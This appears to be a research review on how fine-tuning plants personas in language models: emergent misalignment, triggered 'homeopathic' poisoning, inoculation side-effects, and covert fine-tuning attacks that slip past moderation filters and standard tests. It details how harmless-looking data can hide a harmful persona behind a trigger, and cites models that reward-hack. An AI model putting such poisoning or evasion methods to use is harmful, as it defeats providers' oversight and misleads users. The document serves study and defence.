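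Fine-tuning reduces a loss rather than computing odds. A ratio of 1.1 means that adopting the character lowers the loss by about 0.095 per example, or 19 over the whole file. The closest equivalent to the reasoner's initial odds is how easily training can reach a given change from the starting weights.

Real examples may also be much stronger evidence than the invented ones. Graham and colleagues shifted the original model's answers using only a prompt with five training examples. If each example multiplied the odds by 1.1, all five would multiply them by only 1.6. However, the prompt also presented the examples as how the model should respond, so part of the shift may have come from following an instruction.

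### Why the broad lesson is easier

Because of the house-style problem, the main explanation holds only if training finds a broad change more easily than a narrow one that fits the fine-tuning data equally well. Anna Soligo and colleagues tested this for emergent misalignment in 2026. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo's team found the general solution much easier to achieve than the narrow one, as measured by efficiency and stability.

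Zhang and colleagues searched for the narrow solution by training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice many times, each time with a different learning rate schedule (how the size of the training steps rises and falls). They hoped one run would learn the advice as well as the others but behave better elsewhere. None did so to a meaningful degree. In most of their experiments, across several datasets and models, the better a model had learned its narrow data, the worse it behaved on general questions. The learning rate search covered one dataset and one type of setting, so a narrow solution may exist that these runs missed.

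Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers. The model became broadly misaligned, although a score contains far less information than a written answer, so the model could hardly have learned a villain's attitudes in any detail from the grader. Wang and colleagues conclude that generalised misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already has a representation of it. After this training, o3-mini's written reasoning sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona", whereas the original model's reasoning had often stated that it was ChatGPT.

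### Finding a persona inside the model

If fine-tuning amplifies a persona the model already has, there should be some trace of it in the model's internal activity. Wang and colleagues looked for one in GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits that activity into a large number of features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. They trained the autoencoder on text similar to GPT-4o's pretraining data, then compared how active the features were before and after GPT-4o was fine-tuned on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance.

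Of 2.1 million features, the researchers selected 1,000 that had become more active, then narrowed these to the ten with the strongest control over misalignment. The top one responds mostly to toxic speech by morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Increasing its activity made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and decreasing it in the tuned models suppressed their misalignment. These two interventions matter more than the label, because a feature could easily become more active during training without causing misalignment.

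Several of the other nine features relate to sarcasm, and the mix of features depended on the data. Obviously wrong advice raised features linked to satire, while subtly wrong advice raised one linked to understatement. This fits the mixed results from the classical-music file, where the model seemed to adopt the persona of a fairly specific snob rather than a general conservative.

The features' origin in pretraining is harder to prove. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated this kind of comparison on four open-weight models and again found features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Adjusting single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in well-behaved models and brought misaligned ones back to nearly normal. The researchers also searched a million web documents from an open pretraining corpus for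 text connected with these features and found stories about villains and domination, which is roughly what one would expect from the persona account.

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) measured the activity of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any fine-tuning. The model processed the same answer twice, once after a system message describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. Because the answer was identical, any difference in activity had to come from who was supposed to be speaking. The differences lay along much the same directions in four unrelated subjects, including programming.

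Nadaf then fine-tuned the model while blocking those directions. With the block, none of the tuned model's answers were misaligned, compared with 27.7% without it. Blocking the same number of random directions made no difference. Adding the directions to the untuned model produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers. But the block also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour it was being trained on, so it had nothing to generalise. Without that problem, these results would be close to proof for one model.

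Another of Nadaf's measurements fits the persona account only in part. He calculated how far the first training step pushes the model towards misaligned answers on unrelated questions. Insecure code pushed harder than the same code presented as teaching material, as the account predicts, but ordinary, harmless chat pushed slightly harder still. After full training, the models tuned on insecure code also gave no more misaligned answers than those tuned on the teaching version. Nadaf works alone and tested a single model at a size where the effect is weak, so his results, both for and against the account, need repeating elsewhere.

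In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), narrow fine-tuning induced misalignment, and a few aligned examples seemed to undo it almost immediately. After the researchers adjusted for a superficial difference in the data without changing its meaning, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. Their internal representations drifted back and forth throughout, whether behaviour was getting better or worse. The researchers suspect that some reported misalignment reflects artefacts of the datasets and evaluations. If they are right, a feature that is active in one laboratory's misaligned models may not reliably indicate misalignment in another's.

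All of this internal evidence comes from models trained on wrong or harmful answers. The nearest equivalent for political data is a result that Graham and colleagues cite from another group, also led by a Zhang. That group identified "general political neurons" that link a model's behaviour across political topics. Training on a file of free-market economics could plausibly act on something similar.

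### Predicting how far a behaviour spreads

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) try to predict how widely a trained behaviour will spread. They suggest that the default persona, the character a model adopts when it has no system message, influences the model's answers in every context, even when a system message asks for a different character. Training that changes the default persona should therefore affect behaviour everywhere, while training the model as it plays a very different character should have more local effects.

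A small experiment suggested the idea. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, without a system message, to accept harmful requests, and its acceptance rate rose from 0 to 100%. A system message telling the tuned model to refuse such requests only partly overrode this new default. The model still accepted 26.2% of them, whereas the original model, given the same message, accepted none.

The main test covered 120 tuned models. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on four behaviours, each under 15 different system messages. The behaviours were mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, flattering the user, and writing code that passes the visible tests but fails hidden ones. They tested every tuned model under its own training context and under others, and defined the narrowness of what it had learned as

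$$\text{narrowness}(t) = B(t, t) - \frac{1}{|O|} \sum_{o \in O} B(o, t)$$

where $B(s, t)$ is how strongly a model trained in context $t$ shows the behaviour in context $s$, and $O$ is the set of other contexts, leaving out any that ask for the behaviour outright. A model that mentions goblins in 90% of answers in its training context and in 30% elsewhere would have a narrowness of 60 points.

Before training, the researchers measured how far each context moved the model's internal state from its default. The greater this distance, the narrower the behaviour was after training. The correlation, averaged over the four behaviours, was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama. For Qwen, distance from the default persona accounts for about half the variation in narrowness.

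A correlation like this could have other causes, so Zhao and colleagues changed the distance experimentally. They first trained the model to respond under a "playful" system message as it did by default, which reduced the distance from 0.0221 to 0.0014. Behaviours that the model then learned under the playful message spread more widely, with narrowness falling from 61.9 to 51.3 points for goblins and from 26.0 to 5.6 for flattery. But any earlier training may have caused part of this effect. When the preliminary training involved two unrelated characters, the distance hardly changed (0.0211), but narrowness for flattery still fell to 16.9.

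Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, compare subjects instead of system messages. They trained five open-weight models to give unsafe advice or to flatter, for example on medical questions only, and measured how often the same behaviour appeared on other subjects. The two rates turned out to follow a simple relation:

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}})$$

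Here $p_{\text{in}}$ is the rate of the behaviour on the training subject and $p_{\text{out}}$ the rate on another subject. The probit function, $\Phi^{-1}$, converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. Researchers have to estimate the intercept $\alpha$ and slope $\beta$ for each pair of subjects. With invented values of $\alpha = -0.5$ and $\beta = 0.6$, a model that gives unsafe medical advice half the time would give unsafe advice about home repairs 31% of the time. If its medical rate rose to 84%, the home-repair rate would rise to 54%.

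The line accounts for at least 90% of the variation across models and training settings in all 14 pairs of subjects that Mukherjee and colleagues plot in their main comparison. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along the line. One would expect both results if learning the behaviour and spreading it to other subjects were largely the same change. However, restricting training to a model's later layers could change the slope for unsafe advice.

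Predicting a model that wasn't used in the fitting is harder. The researchers fitted the line to four models, used it to predict the fifth, and scored each prediction by $R^2$, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing that model's average. The median was 0.94 for flattery and 0.67 for unsafe advice, and seven of the 50 tests on unsafe advice scored below zero. The typical error was about 10 percentage points for both behaviours, which is accurate enough to warn a developer of trouble but not to certify a model as safe.

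The rates depend heavily on the criteria used. The researchers' own criteria classed 25.4% of the answers as unsafe, while the stricter criteria from the original work on emergent misalignment classed 4.3% of the same answers as unsafe. The straight-line relation held under both sets of criteria, but it isn't specific to personas. Mukherjee and colleagues borrowed it from research on the accuracy of image and text classifiers, and they found a similar pattern when they trained a model to answer questions about Wikipedia passages. A straight line is therefore compatible with the persona explanation but is only weak evidence for it over other explanations.

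Neither group tested innocuous persona data. The training answers in Mukherjee and colleagues' experiments were openly unsafe or sycophantic, and a reader could spot most of Zhao and colleagues' behaviours in individual answers. Goblins are harmless, but they are easy to spot. The probit relation would also be hard to apply to a persona-pattern file, because someone would have to count how often the persona appears in answers on the training subject, and those answers are designed so that no single one reveals it.

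### Whether fine-tuning only wears away earlier training

The main rival to the persona explanation comes from Giordani (2025), who argues in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* that fine-tuning on insecure code erodes the model's alignment training, so that it moves back towards the behaviour it had after pretraining. He compared three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the pretrained model, the version trained to be a safe assistant, and that version after fine-tuning on insecure code. He measured the probability each version assigned to the words of an answer in which the assistant wishes it could kill dangerous people. The safe assistant assigned lower probabilities as the words became more unethical, while the other two versions assigned them similarly high probabilities.

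Erosion has the advantage of explaining why harmless data can do damage. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-4o became mildly incoherent and misaligned after only five to ten training steps on benign human-written text. Zhang and colleagues trained models on real chemistry answers from a public question-and-answer site. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but the most popular ones also caused some. A sinister persona seems unlikely to explain the misalignment caused by the popular answers.

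Other results fit erosion less well. Wang and colleagues repeated their bad-advice experiments on a version of GPT-4o that had never received safety training, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. It had still learned to be a helpful assistant, though, and fine-tuning could have eroded that. Zhang and colleagues compared misaligned models with their pretrained ancestors question by question. On two large sets of questions, the harmlessness scores of most tuned models differed significantly from the ancestor's, and the average correlation between the two was only about 0.3. A model that had simply reverted should resemble its ancestor more closely.

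The persona account explains one of Giordani's own results at least as well as erosion does. He calculated the learning signals from insecure code and from the same code presented as teaching material, with only the user's request changed, and found that they were often unrelated or even opposed. If training merely overwrote old habits, identical answers should overwrite them in much the same way. The request would matter a great deal if the model were adjusting its picture of who would write such code, since a teacher supplying a requested example is a different sort of person from a programmer who slips in a flaw. Giordani does not present this analysis as definitive proof of erosion.

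The political experiments are the most direct evidence that erosion of earlier training doesn't fully explain the effect. Fine-tuning on right- and left-leaning economics answers moved GPT-4.1 in opposite directions by nearly equal amounts. If fine-tuning had only eroded the model's earlier training, both sets should have moved it the same way. On this measure, almost the whole effect depends on the content of the answers.

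The scores for extremity look different. Both files raised the model's score on the prompts that Graham and colleagues used to probe far-left views. The average increase was 0.23, and the file's politics shifted it by only 0.03 in either direction. A loss of restraint largely unrelated to the particular character would produce this pattern. Erosion and a new persona can evidently occur in the same model, and which one a test detects depends on whether it measures the model's opinions or how far the model will go along with the user.

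Fine-tuning that shifts a model towards a darker persona may also weaken its ability to keep characters distinct and nuanced. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, asked models to fill in a questionnaire about moral values while playing 100 different characters. The original GPT-4o chose one of the two most extreme ratings 19% of the time. After training on insecure code, it did so 73% of the time, and its answers in the same role varied more from one attempt to the next. Costa and Vicente interpret these changes as a decline in the model's ability to simulate different characters.

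Their control group is more relevant to innocuous data. GPT-4o trained on secure, correct code chose the extreme ratings 48% of the time, but its alignment on the usual test questions did not drop. Harmless fine-tuning can therefore make a model's opinions cruder without giving it a new outlook. A similar effect could explain the erratic political ratings Terry got from his sports-team models.

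## When the new behaviour appears only in certain contexts

The models tuned on economics and music showed their new outlook to anyone who raised a relevant subject. Fine-tuning can also make a persona appear only when a trigger is present, such as a user's name or a formatting instruction. A provider whose test questions lack the trigger then sees only normal behaviour.

### Two harmless datasets and the personas they produced

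Later papers describe such a case from the December 2025 work of Betley and colleagues. The training file contained 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 questions with answers that fit Adolf Hitler's biography, such as Wagner as favourite composer. All 90 questions came with the same unusual formatting instruction, which became the trigger. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1 normally identified as ChatGPT after this training, but gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when the prompt included the formatting instruction. It also gave misaligned answers, such as harmful advice or extreme views, to 11% of general test questions.

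The ordinary examples seem to have confined the persona to prompts with the formatting instruction. When Betley and colleagues trained on the 90 examples alone, the persona also appeared without that instruction. This experiment comes closest in this section to a complete persona-pattern attack, because training on harmless biographical facts led to some harmful answers.

Other researchers have reused the design. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) describes each of 44 characters, from Stalin to Marie Curie, with 16 harmless biographical facts, but puts the facts in the prompt instead of a training file.

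The dataset that gave GPT-4.1 its nineteenth-century persona contains 208 obsolete bird names from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838). Ye and colleagues tested for a similar persona, which they describe as answering questions about the present as if it lived in the nineteenth century, when the telegraph was current technology and Victoria was queen. Betley and colleagues found a much weaker effect in an open-weight model and no significant effect in the small Qwen3-8B.

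### How clean examples can create a trigger

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) got a strong effect from Qwen3-8B after all. They trained it on 600 archaic answers to requests for a bird, with the same user name in front of every request. When they then asked it general questions about subjects such as immigration, banking and energy with that user name in the prompt, 8.1% of the answers showed the nineteenth-century persona.

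Clarke and colleagues then added 20,000 clean examples, in which users with other names asked for a bird and the answer was a bird name still in use. The persona now appeared in 71.9% of answers to users with the original name, but in at most about 6% of answers to users with other names. Google's Gemma-3-4b-it reached 77.3%. The researchers call this "homeopathic learning", after the pseudoscientific belief that diluting a remedy makes it stronger, and use the term "poisoned" for the examples associated with the trait.

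The 71.9% probably overstates how often the model adopted a full persona, because a language model judged the answers leniently. The researchers checked 220 answers from related Gemma runs that the judge had counted as nineteenth-century, and the main rater found a coherent persona in only 55.5% of them. On a smaller sample, a stricter second rater found one in 27.5%. If those shares also held for Qwen3-8B, the 71.9% would fall to roughly 40% or 20%. Many of the rejected answers contained archaic fragments without a consistent character, and these too appeared only with the trigger name, so the link to the name is more certain than the strength of the persona.

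In another experiment, Clarke and colleagues told a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for users with the trigger name. A second copy, trained on 5,000 of these lists, never answered ordinary questions in German. After the researchers added 100,000 lists written without the German instruction, the tuned model answered in German 72.0% of the time when the prompt contained the trigger name and never for other names, even though no training example contained a German word.

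Adding clean data also lengthens training, which could have caused the rise by itself. To check, the researchers trained on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps, and the rate stayed at 0%. Even with 20 times as many poisoned lists, German appeared in at most 4.0% of answers.

The number lists are not quite persona-pattern data, since a reader of the whole file would find no German in it. The bird names fit the definition better because each is harmless, and someone who knew old ornithology could notice what they have in common. But the persona they produce is also fairly harmless.

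To test for a more serious outcome, Clarke and colleagues used examples of reward hacking, in which a model games the stated criterion for a task without doing the task well. The trigger was a system message asking for this behaviour. When all the training examples were poisoned, 6.7% of Qwen3-8B's answers under the trigger were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before training. When most of the examples were clean and used an ordinary assistant message, the rate under the trigger was 15.7%. Under the ordinary message it was 4.5%, about the same as before training. The tasks were low-stakes, but a competent reader could see the cheating in individual answers, so this result is weaker evidence about harmless data.

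### Why contrast separates the trigger from the task

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a small regression model. Suppose that two features of a training example could account for its answer: the task, such as naming a bird, and the trigger. The strength of the trait in the answer is then

$$y = b_{\text{task}}\,u + b_{\text{trig}}\,v + \text{noise}$$

where $u$ is 1 if the example contains the task and 0 otherwise, and $v$ is the same for the trigger. The two coefficients $b$ measure how much each feature contributes.

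Every poisoned example contains both features, so the data determine only the sum $b_{\text{task}} + b_{\text{trig}}$. Attributing the whole trait to the task fits the data exactly as well as attributing it to the user's name. A penalty on changes to the original model determines how the regression divides the sum. Clarke and colleagues assume that a network represents the task much more strongly than it represents one name, so linking the trait to the task takes a smaller change. The regression therefore attributes nearly all of the trait to the task. Users who ask about immigration are not asking for the name of a bird, so the model answers them normally whatever their name is.

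A clean example contains the task but neither the trigger nor the trait. It shows that the task alone doesn't produce the trait, which leaves the trigger as the explanation. The regression gives the share of the trait that the model should show in ordinary conversation when the trigger is present:

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ measures how closely the clean tasks resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The constants $a$ and $c$ represent the penalties for attributing the new behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively, and $c$ is much larger than $a$.

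Clarke and colleagues illustrate the formula with $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, $L$ is 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same kind reduces the last term from 30 to 0.015 and raises $L$ to 0.76. If the clean examples are unrelated, $q$ is 0 and $L$ stays at 0.03. With only 100 poisoned examples, $L$ cannot exceed 1/(1 + 15), or about 0.06, however much clean data there is. The similarity between 0.76 and the 72.0% in the German experiment does not confirm the formula, because the researchers chose the constants for illustration and $L$ is not a response rate.

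Measurements inside two of the German models support the explanation better than that coincidence does. The researchers first recorded how a direct instruction to answer in German shifts the original model's internal activity. Training only on poisoned lists shifted activity in the same direction for every user, by about 14% of the instruction's shift for the trigger name and 7% for other names, which was too little to change the model's answers. Training on the mixture produced 82% of the instruction's shift for the trigger name, but moved activity mostly in an unrelated direction for other names.

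Zhao and colleagues found a related difference when they replaced parts of a tuned model's internal activity with the untuned model's and checked whether the learned behaviour weakened. Behaviours that had stayed tied to one system message depended more on the activity at that message, while those that had spread beyond it depended more on the activity at the standard text just before every answer.

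### When the effect fails

The regression correctly predicts several cases in which clean data doesn't help. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from every example in the German experiment, the rate fell to 0% in all nine settings they tried. With fewer than several hundred poisoned lists, Qwen3-8B learned nothing, even with 100,000 clean ones. When general instruction data replaced the clean bird names, the nineteenth-century persona barely appeared, and in the German experiment such data produced no German.

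Unrelated data isn't a reliable safeguard, though. When it replaced only half of the clean number lists, the effect weakened but didn't disappear. In the reward-hacking experiment, the misalignment rate under the trigger was 6.7% with poisoned data alone, 9.7% when general instructions were mixed in, and 6.0% when mathematics problems were mixed in.

The regression fails in other cases. It implies that no number of poisoned examples can teach the trait without clean data, but Gemma learned to answer the trigger name in German from 50,000 or more poisoned lists alone. It also leaves out the optimizer, the rule that turns errors into weight changes. When plain gradient descent replaced the usual adaptive optimizer, Gemma never answered in German. The same change gave Qwen3-8B a weak nineteenth-century persona with or without the trigger name, though these runs may have trained too little. Clarke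 and colleagues call the regression a simplified hypothesis.

An image classifier showed the same rise. The researchers trained a small network on handwritten digits from 0 to 4 that carried a white patch and the false label 7. When they put the patch on digits that had never carried it in training, the network classified 9.8% of them as 7. Adding clean, correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 to the training data raised this to 60.5%. Homeopathic learning therefore doesn't depend on anything specific to language. But the two language models in these experiments have only four and eight billion parameters, and the researchers haven't tested full fine-tuning of larger models.

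### Mixes with visibly harmful data

Dubiński and colleagues tested the larger models in this area, mostly using visibly harmful data. They studied conditional misalignment, which is misaligned behaviour that appears only when the prompt resembles the training context. In their main experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mix of code containing security flaws and ordinary helpful conversations.

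The tuned models rarely gave misaligned answers to the standard questions for emergent misalignment, which have nothing to do with programming (one asks how to make a quick buck). The rate stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. When a system message told the models to format their answers to the same questions as Python code, the rates were 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1, with insecure code making up 20% of the data.

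A second dataset contained recipes with a poisonous ingredient in the fish dishes only. GPT-4o trained on a mix with 20% poisonous recipes gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the researchers added a reference to fishing or the sea, it gave misaligned answers to some of the questions, such as 8.7% of the time when a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip. The model also scored as well as the original on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, so a tester relying on that benchmark would have missed the problem too.

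In the dictator experiment and in these mixes, ordinary examples limited a behaviour that the other examples could teach on their own. In Clarke and colleagues' experiments, the poisoned examples taught little or nothing until clean ones were added. Both kinds of mixture can produce a model that looks normal without the trigger, but only the second kind escapes detection when the suspicious examples are tested alone.

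The results differ in what a reviewer could have seen in the file:

| Training data and model | Harm visible in single examples | Measured behaviour | Without trigger | With trigger |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Archaic bird names, Qwen3-8B | No | 19th-century persona | at most 6.1% | 71.9% |
| Number lists, Qwen3-8B | No | Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Hitler's biography, GPT-4.1 | No | Gives name as Hitler | nothing unusual | 31% |
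| Reward hacking, Qwen3-8B | Yes | Misaligned answers | 4.5% | 15.7% |
| Insecure code (20%), GPT-4o | Yes | Misaligned answers | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Insecure code (20%), GPT-4.1 | Yes | Misaligned answers | below 2.1% | 31.2% |

The rows with harmless data mostly measure behaviour that is odd rather than dangerous. The exception is GPT-4.1 trained on Hitler's biography, which gave misaligned answers 11% of the time. The evidence that harmless examples can hide a *harmful* persona behind a trigger is therefore much weaker than the evidence that they can hide any persona.

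OpenAI also gave Dubiński and colleagues access to fine-tuning without its safety filters. Their results show what a model can learn from the insecure code and the poisonous recipes, but not whether a customer could have got that data past the filters.

Even researchers who are looking for misalignment can miss a trigger. The original paper on emergent misalignment included a control dataset in which users ask for insecure code for teaching purposes, and models trained on it seemed aligned. Dubiński and colleagues retested GPT-4.1 after the same training, but added a remark about preparing class materials to the questions, and 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. For GPT-4o, the figure was only 0.3%.

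### The dictator persona under inoculation

During training, inoculation prompting adds an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour, so that the model associates the behaviour with the instruction. Developers can use this as a defence, but if it works as intended, the instruction may later trigger the behaviour.

Dubiński and colleagues tested this on the Hitler data. They trained ten copies of GPT-4.1 with a system message about adopting an unexpected character in role-play, then asked each model its name, always with the original formatting trigger in the prompt. Without a system message, nine of the ten almost never claimed to be Hitler. With the training message restored, those nine did so nearly 100% of the time. Models trained without inoculation claimed to be Hitler 31% of the time without the message and never with it, so the inoculated training must have created the link between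 the message and the persona.

Other messages brought the persona back less predictably. When instructed to be funny when role-playing, some models never claimed to be Hitler and others did so 90% of the time. Part of that effect was unrelated to inoculation, because the same instruction raised the rate in uninoculated models from 31% to 69%. An instruction *never* to adopt unexpected characters also brought the persona back at substantial rates. When the inoculation message was instead about answering personal questions as a famous twentieth-century figure might, the persona stayed hidden in every run unless the model was given that message or a close paraphrase.

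A model that almost always calls itself Hitler may still answer most questions acceptably, so the name test exaggerates how much the rest of its behaviour changed. After the first kind of inoculation, the models gave misaligned answers to 6% of general questions without a system message and to 13% with the message from training. Without inoculation the rate was 11%.

Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, also found that inoculation prompting leaves unexpected triggers, including prompts that negate the original instruction or merely share its keywords. This supports the earlier finding but is not fully independent of it, since Daniel Tan worked on both papers. The two main papers in this section also share an author, Dubiński.

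### What a clean test is worth

Some data buyers may test each supplier's file by training a model on it alone and looking for strange behaviour. Homeopathic learning can defeat this precaution. A model trained only on the 5,000 number lists produced no German, and neither did one trained only on the clean lists, but a model trained on both answered mostly in German for one user name. The same could happen when a company takes a file that passed its test and merges it with similar data from elsewhere, so the company has to test a model trained on everything it plans to use.

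Providers of hosted fine-tuning already do this, because they test the finished model. Their difficulty is the trigger. To take an invented case, suppose that a provider asks 500 test questions, that one question in 1,000 happens to contain the trigger, and that the persona appears in 72% of answers to such questions. The chance that the test shows no sign of the persona is

$$(1 - 0.001 \times 0.72)^{500} \approx 0.70$$

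If the odds that the model had such a persona were 1 to 100 before the test, a clean result would lower them only to about 1 to 143. The same test would almost certainly detect a persona that appeared in 5% of answers to every kind of question.

More varied questions help only if some of them resemble the training context. Dubiński and colleagues cite an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which, after safety training, a model no longer showed misalignment in chat-style tests, but up to 70% of the misalignment remained in tests where the model acted as an agent. Someone who ran only the chat-style tests would have had reason to think the misalignment was gone.

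Prompts that only resemble a trigger can also bring out the behaviour, which makes it easier for testers to find. Several coding-related prompts, not only the Python one, brought out misalignment in the models trained on insecure code. In Clarke and colleagues' reward-hacking experiment, a system message that resembled the trigger but didn't describe reward hacking still produced misaligned answers 9.5% of the time, compared with 5.0% in the untrained model. A tester who can read the training file can try prompts that resemble it, as auditors do when they adapt their tests to the dataset. Dubiński and colleagues think a tester without the file is unlikely to guess the right cues. The provider of a hosted service has the file, but a company that licenses the finished model usually doesn't.

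## How the attack compares with other covert fine-tuning attacks

A provider that receives a fine-tuning job can inspect individual examples, the whole file and the tuned model. Covert attacks differ in which of these reveals them and in what the attacker gains.

### What a defender can see

Some attackers put harmful content into a secret code that the model learns but reviewers can't read. Others mix a few harmful examples with many harmless ones. Harmless examples can also weaken a model's refusals. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) describes data that moderation tools didn't flag but made models answer a broad range of harmful requests. Popular benign datasets had a similar but smaller effect. Narrow flawed data, such as the insecure code that Wang and colleagues started from, causes emergent misalignment. In subliminal learning, a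 model with a certain trait writes text about something unrelated, and another model trained on that text acquires the trait. Persona-pattern data consists of individually acceptable examples that together suggest a character.

| Training data | One example shows | The whole set shows | A standard test of the tuned model shows | Extra step that can reveal the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded harmful content | Gibberish or odd, harmless text | A code, if someone works it out | Mostly safe answers | Question the model in the same code, or make it report what it learned |
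| A few harmful examples among many | Usually nothing | A small group of rows that don't belong | Depends on the planted rows | Read or summarise every row |
| Harmless examples that weaken refusals | An ordinary helpful answer | Unusual eagerness to comply | Safe answers, or a moderate rise in harmful ones | Repeat the test with prompts that resemble the file |
| Narrow flawed data | A mistake that an expert can find | The same kind of mistake throughout | Some harmful answers, or none if the misalignment is conditional | Have an expert check the answers, and test with prompts that resemble the file |
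| Unrelated data written by another model | Nothing | Nothing a reader can recognise | Often nothing | Ask the model about its preferences, or inspect its internal activity |
| Persona-pattern data | An acceptable answer | A recurring character, if the reader thinks to look for one | Normal ability, and odd opinions only if the questions touch on them | Compare the tuned and untuned models on subjects the file doesn't cover |

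Much of the evidence on standard tests comes from Egler, Schulman and Carlini's *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025). They used OpenAI's service to reproduce eight published attacks, which cover every row of the table except persona-pattern data. The tuned models looked relatively safe when given 330 harmful requests in plain form, but proved severely misaligned when the requests were phrased in the way each attack required.

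Egler and colleagues also ran the training files through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flagged nothing in most of them. The two exceptions included examples from HelpSteer, a public dataset for training assistants. The tool flags about 11% of HelpSteer even without planted rows. In one of the two files, the researchers had planted a few adversarial rows among the HelpSteer examples. The tool flagged some of the ordinary rows, including one that reflected on what death is, but none of the planted ones.

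The tool found nothing in the planted rows because they were the kind that weakens refusals but looks harmless, so that result doesn't mean that openly harmful rows would go undetected in a large file. A filter that checks every row is as likely to catch a harmful one in a large file as in a small one. Dilution works better against a person who reads only a sample. If ten rows in 1,000 are bad, someone who reads 20 at random has about an 82% chance of seeing none of them. In persona-pattern data, by contrast, nearly every row carries the pattern, so someone who reads 20 rows will see it repeatedly but may still not recognise it.

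Encoded data looks the most suspicious to a reader, unless the code resembles ordinary English, and defenders have several ways to expose it, including two that don't require breaking the code. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes an add-on that makes a tuned model report what it has learned. It identified the hidden behaviour at least once for seven of nine codes, although it never mentioned the codes themselves. A later paper, *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), searched for a prompt that would have roughly the same effect as the fine-tuning, and the prompts it recovered contained harmful instructions. Neither paper tested its method on persona-pattern data. A model that has become a snob or a free-marketeer might well describe itself accurately, but the provider would then have to decide whether that persona was a problem.

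### Persona patterns are readable, subliminal traits are not

Subliminal learning is the hardest case for a reviewer, with the lowest detection rate of the eight attacks that Egler and colleagues audited. In *Phantom Transfer* (February 2026), Draganov, Dur and colleagues reported that poisoned data based on subliminal learning survived 11 data-level defences. They recommend inspecting models internally and auditing them after training.

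To check that their defences worked at all, Draganov and colleagues also tried some of them on other people's data, including two datasets by Betley and colleagues, the Hitler biography data and a set about Israeli dishes. A language model told exactly which attack to expect flagged every relevant example in both, and wrongly flagged at most 0.07% of the ordinary ones. Given the same help, it flagged no more than 5.8% of the examples in any of Draganov and colleagues' own four main datasets. A simpler defence, which looks for unusual word frequencies, caught all the Hitler examples but none of those about dishes.

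Someone who knows the persona pattern can see it in the data, whereas even a fully informed reader seems unable to find anything in the subliminal data. I think this is the most important difference between the two attacks for a defender. It also makes the 100% figures less reassuring, because a provider doesn't know in advance to look for Hitler or any other particular character. Draganov and colleagues did not report how a less informed judge would do on these two datasets, and they didn't formally test human reviewers.

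The contrast is less sharp after training. When Draganov and colleagues asked a tuned model about its favourite things, a judge found the answers suspicious every time, compared with 30% of the time for a model trained on clean data. This test worked much less well when the attack included a trigger. The equivalent test for a persona shift would be to ask the model's opinion on subjects far from the training data, as Graham and colleagues did.

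Persona data and insecure code also give different results in a few-shot preview, in which a provider puts some training examples in an untuned model's prompt to see which way fine-tuning would push it. In Graham and colleagues' tests, the economics and music examples often revealed the direction, but the insecure code examples did not reproduce the broad misalignment that fine-tuning on such code can cause. A provider could therefore learn something about persona data before training on it, but a preview that shows no problem would be poor evidence that a file is safe in other respects.

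### Who uses the tuned model

Egler and colleagues assume an attacker who wants help with harmful requests from a model that would normally refuse. They count an attack as successful if the tuned model answers such requests. Encoded content, planted examples and data that weakens refusals all serve this aim. The attacker is also the user, and the harm to others comes from what the attacker does with the answers.

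An attacker of this kind can put up with an unreliable model. Suppose it gives in to one forbidden request in ten, and that the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is then

$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88$$

A persona that shows in one answer in ten is worth much less to the person who planted it. Most users ask a question once, so nine out of ten of them would get an ordinary answer. To influence many people, the attacker needs a persona that appears often, and a persona that appears often is easier for a tester to find. (The numbers are invented, and the conclusion is an inference from them. A trigger changes the calculation by hiding the persona from most testers.)

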